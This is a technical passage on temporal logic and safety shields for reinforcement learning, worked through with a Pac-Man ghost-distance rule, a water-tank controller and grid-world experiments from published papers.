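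A rule that some path must stay open has no such protection. Suppose the only route to the refuge passes within six steps of the ghosts' den. A shield for G far correctly blocks that route, which leaves the agent safe in the corridor but unable to reach the refuge. This is the deletion used in the proof above. Enforcing G far has broken AG EF refuge, which the original maze satisfied.

Control engineers have long called this requirement *nonblocking*. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) defines a supervisor, the counterpart of a shield, as nonblocking if the supervised system can reach a marked state from every state it can enter. In a factory, for example, it should always remain possible to finish assembling a product and return every machine to its initial state. Ehlers and colleagues express this as AG EF acc, where "acc" is true in the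 marked states.

They also prove that if blocking actions can enforce such a rule, there is a single least restrictive way to do it, and it depends only on the current state. AF refuge, which requires the agent to eventually reach the refuge, has no least restrictive solution in general. If the agent can walk back and forth between two rooms before entering the refuge, the designer may allow any finite number of trips. Any such limit can be raised, but without a limit the agent might never arrive.

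The construction in their proof needs a correction, because it can block the only move that leads to the refuge. It marks the states from which the refuge is out of reach, adds the states from which the agent cannot avoid them, and blocks every move that could end in a marked state. Suppose the agent can either wait or dash, and a dash ends in the refuge or in a pit, depending on the ghosts. The construction blocks the dash because of the pit, so the agent can only wait and can't reach the refuge, yet the waiting state is left unmarked. The remedy is to work out again which states can reach the refuge by the remaining moves, mark those that can't, and repeat until nothing changes. This correctly marks the waiting state too, since no way of blocking actions could satisfy the rule there.

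A deterministic policy deletes far more arrows than a shield does, because it leaves only one action in each state. If the agent's policy is to walk past the refuge every time, AG EF refuge is false on the paths the policy can produce, even though the door is open. Whether this matters depends on the designer's purpose. A designer who wants an operator to be able to send the agent to a refuge at any moment should check the rule on the moves the shield allows, rather than on those the policy selects.

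The ghosts can also remove paths by doing less than the model allows. This matters for shields because their models are usually abstractions, which include everything the real ghosts can do and often more. If every path in the abstraction keeps a rule, so does every path in the real maze. But a path to the refuge may exist in the abstraction only because the model lets a ghost step out of the doorway, a move the real ghost never makes. Ehlers and colleagues make the same point about environments in general. A formula that begins with E may hold when the environment can do anything but fail when it is more limited.

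Requiring that certain futures remain possible can also close a loophole in conditional rules. Under the rule "if the ghosts keep leaving their den, the agent must keep collecting dots", an agent could seal the den and comply without collecting anything. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) gives an example with the same structure. The supervisor must ensure that if the system keeps returning to one state, it also keeps returning to another, and it must never prevent the system from visiting the first state again. The second requirement stops the supervisor from satisfying the conditional rule by making its condition false.

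### Whose choices the quantifiers range over

Before training, the arrows of the maze combine the agent's choices with those of the ghosts, and A and E range over both. AG far requires the agent to stay far from ghosts even if it chooses to walk straight towards one, so it fails in almost any non-trivial maze. EG far requires only one path on which the agent stays far, and that path may depend on the ghosts turning away at every junction. The designer needs a condition between the two, which holds if the agent has a strategy that keeps it far from the ghosts whatever they do.

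Four small mazes show the difference. In each, the agent starts far from the ghosts, takes the left or right corridor, and stays there.

| Ghosts | AG far | Some strategy guarantees far | EG far |
|---|---|---|---|
| cannot approach either corridor | yes | yes | yes |
| may approach the left corridor only | no | yes | yes |
| may approach either corridor or stay away | no | no | yes |
| always approach the agent's corridor | no | no | no |

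A shield is typically used in cases like the second maze, where it would block the left corridor. It would be wrong to conclude from AG far that the second maze is hopeless, or from EG far that the third is safe.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents a logic, ATL, that expresses the middle column directly. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G far holds at a state if the agent has a strategy, a choice of move for every possible history, that keeps "far" true whatever the other players do. The double brackets can contain any set of players. Empty brackets mean the same as A, and brackets containing every player mean the same as E. Alur and colleagues point out that finding a controller that keeps a system within its safe states amounts to checking a formula of this form. A shield algorithm performs this check by solving the game between the agent and the ghosts.

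CTL cannot make this distinction, because the graph doesn't record who makes which choice. In an example by Alur and colleagues, a process sets a variable x and its environment sets a variable y. In one version the environment must choose y without seeing the new value of x, and in the other it may copy that value. Both versions have the same states, labels and arrows, so they satisfy the same CTL formulas. But the environment can keep x and y equal forever only in the second version. Likewise, a ghost that sees which corridor the agent has taken can always follow, while one that must choose at the same moment may guess wrong.

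The refuge rule has the same ambiguity. AG EF refuge holds even if a ghost could block the only doorway for ever, because on some path the ghost moves away. Alur and colleagues call this collaborative possibility. They found it in the published specification of a computer memory system, where the CTL formula guaranteed only that a processor could eventually read and write if all the other processors cooperated. The stronger, adversarial version for the maze is AG ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F refuge, which requires that the agent can force its way to a refuge from every state.

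The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G (far ∧ ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F refuge) combines this with the distance rule. It requires the agent to stay far from ghosts and always have a way to the refuge. But the inner brackets let the agent adopt a new strategy that need not keep the distance rule, so the route to the refuge may lead right past a ghost. If the route must also be safe, the inner formula should be ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ (far U refuge), which requires "far" at every step until the agent arrives.

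Once training ends and the policy is fixed, CTL is sufficient again. Under a deterministic policy, only the ghosts' choices create branches, so AG far means that the agent stays far whatever the ghosts do. A random policy adds a branch for every action it takes with positive probability. Epsilon-greedy exploration gives every action a positive probability, so if an unshielded agent keeps exploring, its tree has every branch it had before training, and AG far fails wherever it failed before. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G far holds before training if and only if AG far holds under at least one policy.

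None of these quantifiers measures likelihood. EF refuge is true even if the agent's chance of reaching the refuge is one in a million. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces A and E with bounds on probability.

### CTL* and the cost of checking

CTL* contains both LTL and CTL. It doesn't require every temporal operator to have its own quantifier, so it allows A F G far, which means the same as F G far in LTL. It can also express combinations that neither LTL nor CTL can, such as (A F G far) ∧ (AG EF refuge), which means that the ghosts eventually stay away for good and a refuge always remains reachable. If CTL could express this, replacing "refuge" with "true" would give a CTL formula for F G far, which doesn't exist. Replacing "far" with "true" rules out LTL in the same way.

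A model checker evaluates a CTL formula from the inside out, marking the states where each part holds. Gordon describes the procedure for EF. In the four-state maze, the checker first marks the refuge, then every state with an arrow to a marked state, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. It marks the junction and then the corridor, but never the caught state. To check AG EF refuge, the checker makes a second pass, working backward from the caught state and ruling out every state that can lead there. This rules out the junction and the corridor, so the formula holds only in the refuge.

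Checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. For LTL, the time is also proportional to the size of the model, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the formula because the checker usually translates the formula into an automaton first. In the worst case, an LTL formula of length ten multiplies the time by about 1,000 rather than ten. Katoen gives the same exponential bound for CTL* as for LTL, so by this measure the extra expressive power of CTL* adds little time.

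He warns that checking a rule both logics can express doesn't necessarily take less computation in CTL, since the LTL formula may be exponentially shorter. His example is the property that a graph has no path visiting every vertex exactly once, which LTL formulas of moderate length can state. If CTL formulas of moderate length could also state it, model checking would solve a famously hard problem in polynomial time, which most computer scientists consider impossible. The choice of logic hardly matters for G far, because in either logic the checker only has to search the reachable states for one without "far".

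Like CTL, ATL can be checked quickly, in time proportional to the size of the game and the length of the formula. However, the size of the game includes every combination of moves. If the agent and each of four ghosts have four moves, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations in each state. Checking ATL*, which extends ATL as CTL* extends CTL, takes far longer, and the time can grow doubly exponentially.

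The size of the model is usually a bigger obstacle than the length of the formula. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) points out that most specifications are short, while the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A maze with 100 cells, one agent, four ghosts and 40 dots has up to 100⁵ × 2⁴⁰ states, or about 10²². The distance to the ghosts doesn't depend on the dots, so a model for the ghost rule can leave them out and have only up to ten billion states.

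## Writing the rule "never within six steps of a ghost"

The ghost rule depends only on where the agent and the ghosts are. To write it formally, a designer defines a distance, then a proposition about that distance, and finally a formula about the proposition. A simple choice on a grid is the *Manhattan distance*, the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells when walls are ignored. For an agent at (x, y) and a ghost at (u, v), it is

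d = |x − u| + |y − v|.

An agent at (3, 4) and a ghost at (8, 6) are 5 + 2 = 7 steps apart. The proposition "far" is true when d ≥ 7 for every ghost. In open space, each ghost rules out 85 cells, compared with 61 if the threshold were d ≥ 6.

The rule is G far in LTL or, equivalently, AG far in CTL. The number six appears only in the definition of "far", not in either formula. (Six is an illustration, not a value from a published experiment.) MASA, a software library by Goodall and colleagues, keeps the definition and the formula separate in code. MASA's *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* explains that a small automaton checks the rule by reading only the labels. For G far, the automaton needs just two states, "not yet broken" and "broken". A designer who wants four steps instead of six changes the labelling function but not the automaton, though any shield has to be computed again. The simulated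 car of Alshiekh and colleagues works in a similar way. Its shield receives information about which side of the car is less than 60 pixels from a wall, but not the exact distance.

Much of a rule's meaning therefore depends on how its labels are defined. In MASA's *Pacman*, "food" is true only if the ghost is not in the same cell. An agent that reaches the food at the same moment as the ghost has not yet satisfied F food, which a reader could not tell from the formula alone.

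The formula also doesn't specify how reliably a policy must satisfy it. For a hard rule, every run must satisfy G far. But *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) defines a policy as satisfying a formula if it does so with any probability above zero. By that definition, a policy that keeps its distance in one game out of a thousand satisfies G far. This does little harm in the paper's method, which searches for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula, but it would make a poor safety guarantee.

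### Distance through walls or around them

Suppose the agent and a ghost are in parallel corridors with a wall between them. Their Manhattan distance is two, but the ghost would have to walk 20 steps to reach the agent. "Far" is then false if it uses Manhattan distance, but true if it uses the shortest path through the maze.

Except through a tunnel, a path around walls is never shorter than the Manhattan distance, so the path version usually forbids fewer states. If a tunnel joins the left and right edges of a maze 19 cells wide, a ghost at one end is one step from an agent at the other, although their Manhattan distance is 18. The Manhattan version would allow this state, even though the ghost could catch the agent on the next move.

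Path distance is usually the better choice for a rule meant to prevent contact, while Manhattan distance suits ghosts that can pass through walls. Path distance takes slightly more work because the designer has to search the maze once from every open cell and store the results, which takes a table of 10,000 entries for 100 cells. Jansen and colleagues already model the maze as a graph of cells and connections, so the search needs no further information.

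The path distance from the ghost to the agent can also differ from the distance from the agent to the ghost. If a ghost cannot turn around in a corridor, it may need a long detour to reach an agent right behind it, while the agent could walk into the ghost in one step. The cautious choice is to use the shorter of the two distances.

### After each move or after each round

Jansen and colleagues let the agent and the ghosts move one after another, and each state records whose turn it is. With four ghosts, a full round passes through five states, and G far applies to all of them. Suppose a ghost is seven steps away, the agent steps towards it, and the ghost then steps away. The distance goes from 7 to 6 and back to 7, so this round breaks G far.

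A designer who cares only about the distance at the end of each round can add a proposition "turn", which is true when the agent is next to move, and write G (turn → far). This version accepts the round above. It is weaker than G far by only one step. The distance to a ghost changes only when the agent or that ghost moves, so it cannot drop below six between two checks at which it is at least seven.

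If the agent and every ghost must move one cell each round, the Manhattan distance between the agent and each ghost changes by two or stays the same. If there is only one ghost and it starts an odd number of steps away, the distance is odd at every check, so "at least six" and "at least seven" are the same rule. This fails if the agent can stay where it is, as it can in MASA.

The order of moves also explains the threshold in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Pacman* by CodeMaxx, a 2018 course project at IIT Bombay according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safe-RL-Pacman*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Pacman* counts a move as unsafe if the agent ends up at a Manhattan distance of less than two from the ghost. The ghost moves next, so it could immediately catch an agent one step away, but not an agent two steps away.

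The project's LTL formula doesn't match this check. According to the accompanying explanation, the formula requires only that the agent is not *always* dead two steps ahead. A run in which the agent survives its first two steps and dies on the third satisfies that condition. The intended rule, that the agent is never dead, needs the negation inside the "always", as in G ¬dead.

### Games that start near a ghost

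If a game starts with a ghost four steps away, the agent has broken `G far` before its first move. A designer who expects such starts needs a different formula. The table compares five candidate formulas on three runs. Each run's column heading lists the distance to the nearest ghost at each step. In the first and third runs, the distance stays at eight after the last number listed.

| Formula | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 … | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 … | 4, 7, 5, 7, 8 … |
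|---|---|---|---|
| G far | no | no | no |
| far → G far | yes | yes | yes |
| G (far → X far) | yes | yes | no |
| XXX G far | yes | no | yes |
| G (far → X far) ∧ XXX far | yes | no | no |

The formula far → G far tests "far" only at the start, so if a ghost is nearby then, the formula is true whatever happens, and the agent is free to approach ghosts for the rest of the game. G (far → X far) requires the agent to stay far once it has become far, but lets it remain near a ghost forever. XXX G far gives the agent three steps to get away and does not restrict what it does during those steps. The last formula combines a deadline with a ban on coming back, and is probably closest to what most designers would want. All five are safety properties, so a shield can enforce any of them from states where the agent can comply.

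### Several ghosts, some of them harmless

With four ghosts, the designer can define a separate proposition for each, from far₁ to far₄, and let "far" mean that all four are true. G far is then equivalent to G far₁ ∧ G far₂ ∧ G far₃ ∧ G far₄. An agent that can keep each of the four rules separately may still be unable to keep them all at once, because two ghosts may approach from opposite ends of a corridor.

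"Eventually" does not split in the same way. The formula F far requires a moment when all the ghosts are far away, whereas F far₁ ∧ F far₂ allows the first ghost to be far away at one moment and the second at another.

In the arcade game, a large dot makes the ghosts harmless for a few seconds, and the agent can then chase them for points. With one ghost, the rule becomes G (dangerous → far). With several, each ghost needs its own condition:

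G ((dangerous₁ → far₁) ∧ (dangerous₂ → far₂) ∧ … ).

If "dangerous" meant only that at least one ghost is dangerous, the agent would have to avoid the harmless ghosts too, even when the only dangerous one was on the far side of the maze.

The difficult moment comes when a ghost becomes dangerous again. If the agent is three steps away at that point, it has broken the rule without making a move, so it has to retreat in advance. This requires a timer in the state. If the model allows a ghost to recover at any moment, a shield has to keep the agent away from harmless ghosts as well, which makes the exception useless. The designer could instead allow a short delay:

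G ((dangerous ∧ X dangerous ∧ XX dangerous) → XX far).

This requires the agent to be far from a ghost only from the third consecutive step on which the ghost is dangerous.

### A limit on time spent near a ghost

Sometimes a brief approach is acceptable but a long one is not. In a 9 × 9 grid world by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot may cross a bomb but must not stay on it for more than two consecutive steps. The corresponding rule for ghosts is

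G (far ∨ X far ∨ XX far),

which means that among any three consecutive states, the agent is far from all ghosts in at least one.

An agent can comply with this rule while spending two-thirds of its time near a ghost, by repeatedly taking two steps near it and one step far from it. It may also spend those two steps right next to the ghost. To keep the agent from getting that close, the designer can define a second proposition, "apart", which is true when every ghost is at least three steps away, and add G apart. The robot's rules have the same structure, since it must also never crash into a wall.

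Limiting the total time near ghosts, rather than the length of each approach, requires a count that never resets. For a limit of two steps in the whole game, the formula is

¬F (¬far ∧ X F (¬far ∧ X F ¬far)),

which rules out three separate positions without "far". Each extra step that the designer allows adds another layer to the formula.

### Six steps or six rounds

"Six steps" can also be a length of time. On this reading, the rule is that no possible future has a ghost catching the agent within six rounds. Let "caught" be true when a ghost shares the agent's cell, and let one step of the model be a full round. EF≤6 caught then means that on some path a ghost catches the agent within six rounds. Basic CTL has no symbol for the bound, but a designer can spell it out as caught ∨ EX (caught ∨ EX ( … )), with six copies of EX. The rule becomes

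AG ¬EF≤6 caught.

Taken literally, this formula is equivalent to AG ¬caught, which isn't what the designer wants. If some path leads to a state where the agent is caught, that state satisfies EF≤6 caught, because the bound includes zero rounds, and the rule fails. If no path leads to such a state, the rule holds. The same would be true with a bound of six hundred rounds.

The bound matters only if EF and AG range over different sets of moves. EF has to cover every move the agent and the ghosts could make in the unrestricted maze, while AG covers only the moves that a shield still allows. The designer can evaluate ¬EF≤6 caught for every state of the unrestricted maze and store the result as a new proposition, "clear". Defining "clear" takes a CTL formula, but the rule to enforce is then G clear, which can be written in LTL.

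If the agent and a ghost walk towards each other, they can close a gap of up to twelve steps in six rounds. A state is therefore clear only if every ghost is at least thirteen steps away along the shortest path. The next table compares this condition with the spatial rule, using Manhattan distance for "far".

| Nearest ghost | far | clear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps away in a straight corridor | no | no |
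| 10 steps away in a straight corridor | yes | no |
| 15 steps away in a straight corridor | yes | yes |
| behind a wall, 2 steps away but 20 by the shortest path | no | yes |

Neither rule implies the other. The temporal rule forbids the second state and the spatial rule forbids the fourth.

"Clear" may be too cautious, since it counts futures in which the agent walks straight into a ghost. If we assume that the agent stands still for six rounds, a ghost must cover the whole distance and can catch the agent only from six or fewer steps away. The temporal rule then matches the spatial rule based on path distance, which justifies the threshold of seven.

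A third version assumes that the agent flees as well as it can. Whether a ghost catches it then depends on the shape of the maze. A single ghost of equal speed never catches the agent on a long circular corridor, however close it starts, but a ghost six steps away catches an agent that is at the end of a dead end. This version needs the strategy operator of ATL.

### Two published Pac-Man rules

Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, gave a Pac-Man agent the task

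F ((food1 ∧ F food2) ∨ (food2 ∧ F food1)) ∧ G ¬ghost.

The agent has to eat two pieces of food in either order and never let a ghost catch it. The first part could be shortened to the equivalent F food1 ∧ F food2, since whichever food comes first, the other follows. The second part is a distance rule with zero in place of six, because "ghost" is true only when a ghost has caught the agent. Unlike G far alone, the full formula also requires the agent to eat.

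The ghosts in this game chase the agent with probability 0.9 and otherwise move at random. The agent learned its policy over 186,000 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning with fixed rewards failed to find an optimal one. The rule does not constrain the agent during training. When a ghost catches the agent, the episode ends, and the agent learns from the reward it missed.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) expresses its rule as a short logic program instead of an LTL formula. The agent has twelve sensors, one for each cell that is one or two steps away, and each sensor gives the probability that a ghost is in its cell. The program covers the next two rounds and assumes that the agent makes its chosen move and then stands still, while each ghost may stay or move to any neighboring cell in each round. A move is safe if no ghost could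 be in the agent's cell after either round.

This is the temporal reading with two rounds instead of six, and it also reduces to a distance check. A move is unsafe if it takes the agent to a cell within two steps of a ghost's present position. If the agent moves up, for example, seven of the twelve sensors cover positions where a ghost would make the move unsafe. If one of the seven gives a probability of 0.6 and the others give zero, the move is safe with probability 0.4. The program encodes only which ghost moves are possible, not how likely they are, so with perfect sensors every move is safe with probability 0 or 1.

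| Rule | What it forbids | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hasanbeig and colleagues | sharing a cell with a ghost | in every state |
| CodeMaxx | being less than 2 steps from the ghost | after the agent's move |
| Yang and colleagues | moving to a cell within 2 steps of a ghost's present position | before the agent's move |
| G far | being within 6 steps of a ghost | in every state |

The twelve sensors do not reach quite far enough for the two-round rule. If a ghost is three steps straight ahead and the agent moves towards it, the ghost can catch the agent in the second round, but no sensor covers the ghost's starting cell. If the ghost also approaches in the first round, it ends up next to the agent, and the program counts all five of the agent's actions as unsafe. Detecting the ghost in time would take 24 sensors, the number Yang and colleagues use for a three-round look-ahead.

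This gap may explain some of the violations in their experiments. With one ghost and perfect sensors, their normalized scores correspond to about 4,500 violations in 600,000 training steps for the shielded agent. An agent without a shield had about 6,400.

Increasing the look-ahead from one round to three lowered the normalized violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the return slightly, but the program's compiled form grew from 116 elements to 8,246. At four rounds, it had 373,676 elements and took 27 seconds to evaluate. By the same pattern, a look-ahead of six rounds would need 84 sensors and would be impractical in this form.

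Much of this computation seems avoidable for this rule. The program treats the sensors as independent, so the probability that a move is safe is the product of the probabilities that each relevant cell is empty. Even for six rounds, that product has at most 84 factors. The general program is more useful when the designer wants to state assumptions about how ghosts move that can't be expressed as a distance.

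## From a formula to a list of allowed actions

The formula G far determines whether a run is acceptable, but an agent at a junction needs a list of the turns it may take. A shield provides that list, and it has to account for what can happen well beyond the next move. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Before training, their method uses the formula and a coarse model of the environment to compute the states from which the agent can keep the rule whatever happens. The shield then allows only moves that are certain to lead to such a state.

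### From the rule to a game

The method first translates the formula into a *safety automaton*, a finite-state machine that reads the labels and actions of a run one step at a time. If the run completes a bad prefix, the automaton enters an error state. G far needs one ordinary state besides the error state. The valve rule for the hot-water tank needs six, because the controller's options depend on whether the valve is open or closed and how long it has kept that setting (one second, two seconds, or three or more).

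A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how water or ghosts move. It must accept every sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce. The abstraction of the tank has 100 states, one for each litre of water. While the valve is open, the level rises by up to two litres per second or stays the same. While it is closed, the level falls by at most one litre per second. The abstraction leaves out how likely each change is and how much energy the heater uses at each level. The agent learns about the energy use from its rewards.

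Pairing every state of one automaton with every state of the other gives 600 combinations for the tank. Adding one state for a broken rule and one for behavior that contradicts the abstraction brings the total to 602. Alshiekh and colleagues treat these states as positions in a *safety game*. In each round, the environment chooses the next observation and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if it never reaches the state for a broken rule, however long the game lasts. The method treats the environment as an opponent because the guarantee must cover everything the environment might do, including the worst case.

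### Removing the losing states

The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the states in which the rule is still intact. It removes each state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent no way to stay in the set. This may cause other states to fail the same test, so the algorithm repeats the pass until one removes nothing. Every earlier pass removes at least one state, so the process always ends.

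Near the bottom of the tank, removing one state leads the algorithm to remove another. Suppose the level is between one and two litres and the valve has been closed for two seconds. The controller must keep it closed for a third second, and the level may fall below one litre in that time. That counts as a violation, so the algorithm removes this state. It then removes the state with one litre more and the valve closed for one second, because the only legal action there may lead to the first state.

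Suppose the level is between three and four litres and the valve has been open for at least three seconds. This state stays in the winning region because the controller can leave the valve open. But closing it might lead to a removed state, so the shield blocks "close". Closing the valve would do no harm if the level stayed constant for a second, but that is not guaranteed.

The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for at least three seconds, letting in up to two litres per second. It allows the controller to close an open valve only when the level is at least four litres. Neither limit appears in the specification, which contains only the limits of 0 and 100 litres and the three-second minimum.

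### A ring of sixteen cells

The ghost rule can be worked out by hand in a simple maze, a ring of sixteen cells with one agent and one ghost. In each round the ghost moves first and the agent second, and each may step to a neighboring cell or stay still. The rule applies after every move. Because all cells are alike, a state consists only of the distance between the agent and the ghost, from 0 to 8, and whose turn it is.

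Under "never within six", four states are safe to begin with. The distance is 7 or 8, and either player may be next to move. If the distance is 7 and the ghost is next, it can step to distance 6, so the first pass removes this state. The second pass removes nothing:

- At distance 8 with the ghost to move, the ghost can stay or step to distance 7, and the agent can respond to either.
- At distance 7 with the agent to move, the agent can step away to distance 8.
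- At distance 8 with the agent to move, the agent can stay.

These three states are the winning region, and the shield allows exactly one action each turn. At distance 7 the agent must step away, because staying would let the ghost step to distance 6. At distance 8 the agent must stay, because the two are on opposite sides of the ring and a step in either direction would bring them closer. The ghost's moves therefore determine the agent's entire route, so the agent has no choices that learning could improve.

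"Never caught" is the same kind of rule with a forbidden radius of zero. The first pass removes only the state at distance 1 with the ghost to move, and the second removes nothing.

| Distance when the agent moves | Allowed under "never within six" | Allowed under "never caught" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rule already broken | step away |
| 2 | rule already broken | step away or stay |
| 3 to 6 | rule already broken | all three actions |
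| 7 | step away | all three actions |
| 8 | stay | all three actions |

Sixteen cells is also the smallest ring on which the agent can keep the six-step rule. On a ring of 14 or 15 cells, the distance is at most 7. The first pass again removes the states at distance 7 where the ghost moves next. The second removes those where the agent moves next, because every action now leads to a removed state or breaks the rule. No states remain, so the rule is unrealizable and no shield can enforce it. For a forbidden radius of k, the same calculation gives a minimum of 2k + 4 cells.

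### A dead end off the ring

The ring has n cells, where n is even, and one of them, the junction, now opens onto a dead-end corridor of m cells with something valuable at the far end. "Distance" means the length of the shortest path. The agent can safely visit the end of the corridor only if it can get back to the junction before the ghost cuts it off.

Suppose the agent is at the junction and about to move. It needs m moves to reach the end and m more to return. The ghost moves between each pair of consecutive agent moves, so it makes 2m − 1 moves before the agent is back. At that point the ghost is next to move, and the agent is safe only if the distance is at least k + 2, as on the plain ring. The ghost must therefore start at least

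(2m − 1) + (k + 2) = 2m + k + 1

cells from the junction.

The greatest possible distance between two cells on the ring is n/2. But the ghost has just moved, and if it approaches at every opportunity, it is at most n/2 − 1 cells away. The agent can therefore make the visit only if n/2 − 1 ≥ 2m + k + 1, which means

n ≥ 4m + 2k + 4.

For a corridor of three cells, the ring needs at least 28 cells under "never within six" and 16 under "never caught". In the 16-cell ring, the ghost is seven cells from the junction when the agent enters the corridor and two cells from it when the agent comes out. The ghost then steps next to the agent, which must keep running.

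On the 16-cell ring, the shield for the six-step rule never lets the agent enter the corridor. Suppose the agent is at the junction and the ghost is on the opposite side of the ring, eight cells away. The shield blocks a step into the corridor even though it would increase the distance to nine. If the ghost then approached, the agent would break the rule whether it returned to the junction, with the ghost only seven cells away and next to move, or stayed in the corridor, where the ghost could trap it.

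The formula assumes that the ghost approaches at every move. If the ghost keeps its distance, a smaller ring may be enough, because the shield decides one move at a time and lets the agent continue as long as the agent can still get out. When the agent reaches the end of the corridor, the ghost must be at least m + k + 2 cells from the junction, which is possible if n ≥ 2m + 2k + 4. For a three-cell corridor, that is 22 cells under the six-step rule and 10 under "never caught". In a ring of intermediate size, the ghost's moves determine whether the agent reaches the end. A ghost that stands at the junction can prevent a visit on a ring of any size.

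A visit also shortens the agent's lead. On the 28-cell ring, the ghost is 13 cells away when the agent enters the corridor and 8 when it leaves. Both move at the same speed, so the agent cannot regain its lead while the ghost keeps chasing it. The bound of 28 cells therefore covers only one visit, and a second requires the ghost to slow down or turn back.

### Listing actions or correcting them

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to a learner. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from before each move. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Both shields use the same winning region. On the ring at distance 2, under "never caught", a preemptive shield offers "step away" and "stay". A post-posed shield allows either of these but replaces a step towards the ghost with one of them.

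The preemptive version requires a learner that can work with a changing list of actions. The post-posed version also works with a finished policy that nobody can modify, and the agent doesn't need to know that the shield exists. However, the shield's substitute action is arbitrary and may be a poor one. To reduce this problem, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The shield picks an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe.

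When the shield replaces an action, the agent can penalize the action it proposed, which teaches it to avoid that action without ever carrying it out. Or it can credit the proposed action with the reward that the substitute earned, in which case it may never learn that the action was unsafe. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training, because even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy proposes only safe actions.

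A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues require that the learner be able to observe the shield's state and that the shield's way of choosing substitute actions not change over time. For the tank, the learner therefore has to know how long the valve has kept its present setting. For the ghost rule on the ring, it only needs to know the positions and whose turn it is.

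### What the theorems guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every run under their shield satisfies the specification, whatever the agent learns or tries, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The proof follows from the definition of the winning region. From any state in the region, whatever the environment does next, the agent has an action that keeps it in the region, and the shield allows only such actions.

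The guarantee holds only if the run starts in the winning region. On the 16-cell ring, if the game starts at distance 7 with the ghost to move, the rule has not yet been broken, but the shield cannot prevent a violation. The guarantee also depends on a complete abstraction. If the abstraction allows the ghost to move only one cell at a time but the ghost occasionally moves two, the ghost can go from distance 8 to distance 6 in a single move.

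When the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the agent as having won the game, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. If a designer implements this literally, the shield will allow every action for the rest of the run, including a step straight towards the ghost. Since the event proves that the abstraction is wrong, a designer could instead use it to trigger an alarm and stop the agent.

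Alshiekh and colleagues also prove *minimal interference*, which means the shield blocks no more than it must. For every action it blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the abstraction and the run so far. In that environment, taking the action creates a positive probability of breaking the rule, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield built only from the abstraction cannot rule out this environment, so it has to block the action.

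The real environment may be less dangerous than the one in the proof. Suppose the ghost on the 16-cell ring can only walk clockwise or stay. With an abstraction that lets the ghost walk both ways, the shield still allows one action each turn. With a more accurate abstraction, the shield allows two actions at distance 8. The agent can stay, or it can step clockwise, which puts it seven cells behind the ghost. The ghost can't turn around, so it can't close that gap on its next move. The shield that blocks the clockwise step also satisfies the minimal-interference theorem, but only relative to its own abstraction.

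The abstraction also contains no probabilities, so a ghost that turns around once in a million moves restricts the agent as much as one that turns around half the time. Probabilistic shields account for these frequencies.

### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

The first experiments were small. In the 2017 version of their paper, Alshiekh and colleagues trained the robot in the 9 × 9 grid with bombs to visit colored regions in a fixed order. Computing the shield for its rules about walls and bombs took 2 seconds. In a second, 15 × 9 grid, the robot had to avoid walls and an opponent that circled the center, and this shield took 0.6 seconds to compute. In both grids, only the learners without a shield received negative rewards. The shielded learners also tended to learn faster.

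Although every shield in this comparison enforced the same rule, the way it handled corrections changed what the agent learned. In the larger grid, the only learner to find the best route submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for corrected actions. Learners that submitted a single action, or that received penalties, settled on worse routes.

The same paper reports results for shields on three other tasks. A simulated car with a shield never crashed, while one without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In the tank task, learners found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations of two surfacing rules and did not change the agent's score.

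The conference version that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018 adds an 18 × 5-cell maze modelled on Pac-Man, with one ghost. They computed the shield in less than 7 seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode onwards. The rule only prohibited collisions with the ghost. The result therefore shows that a shield can prevent contact without interfering with the task, but it does not show that the agent could also have cleared the maze if it had to stay far from the ghost.

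In the two grid experiments with the robot, the shield had a precise model of the environment. This suits a test of the algorithm, but it skips the work of obtaining a model, which is often the hardest part of applying the algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

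### Why synthesis can be expensive

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to its size, which depends on the size of the two automata. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) points out that the safety automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Ignoring constant factors, a formula of length five could need 2³², or about four billion, states.

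One exponential arises because the automaton has to track which parts of the formula the rest of the run must still satisfy, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. A nondeterministic automaton can guess how the run will continue, so it tracks only one combination at a time. But a shield needs a deterministic automaton, which has to track every combination that is still possible, and this adds the second exponential.

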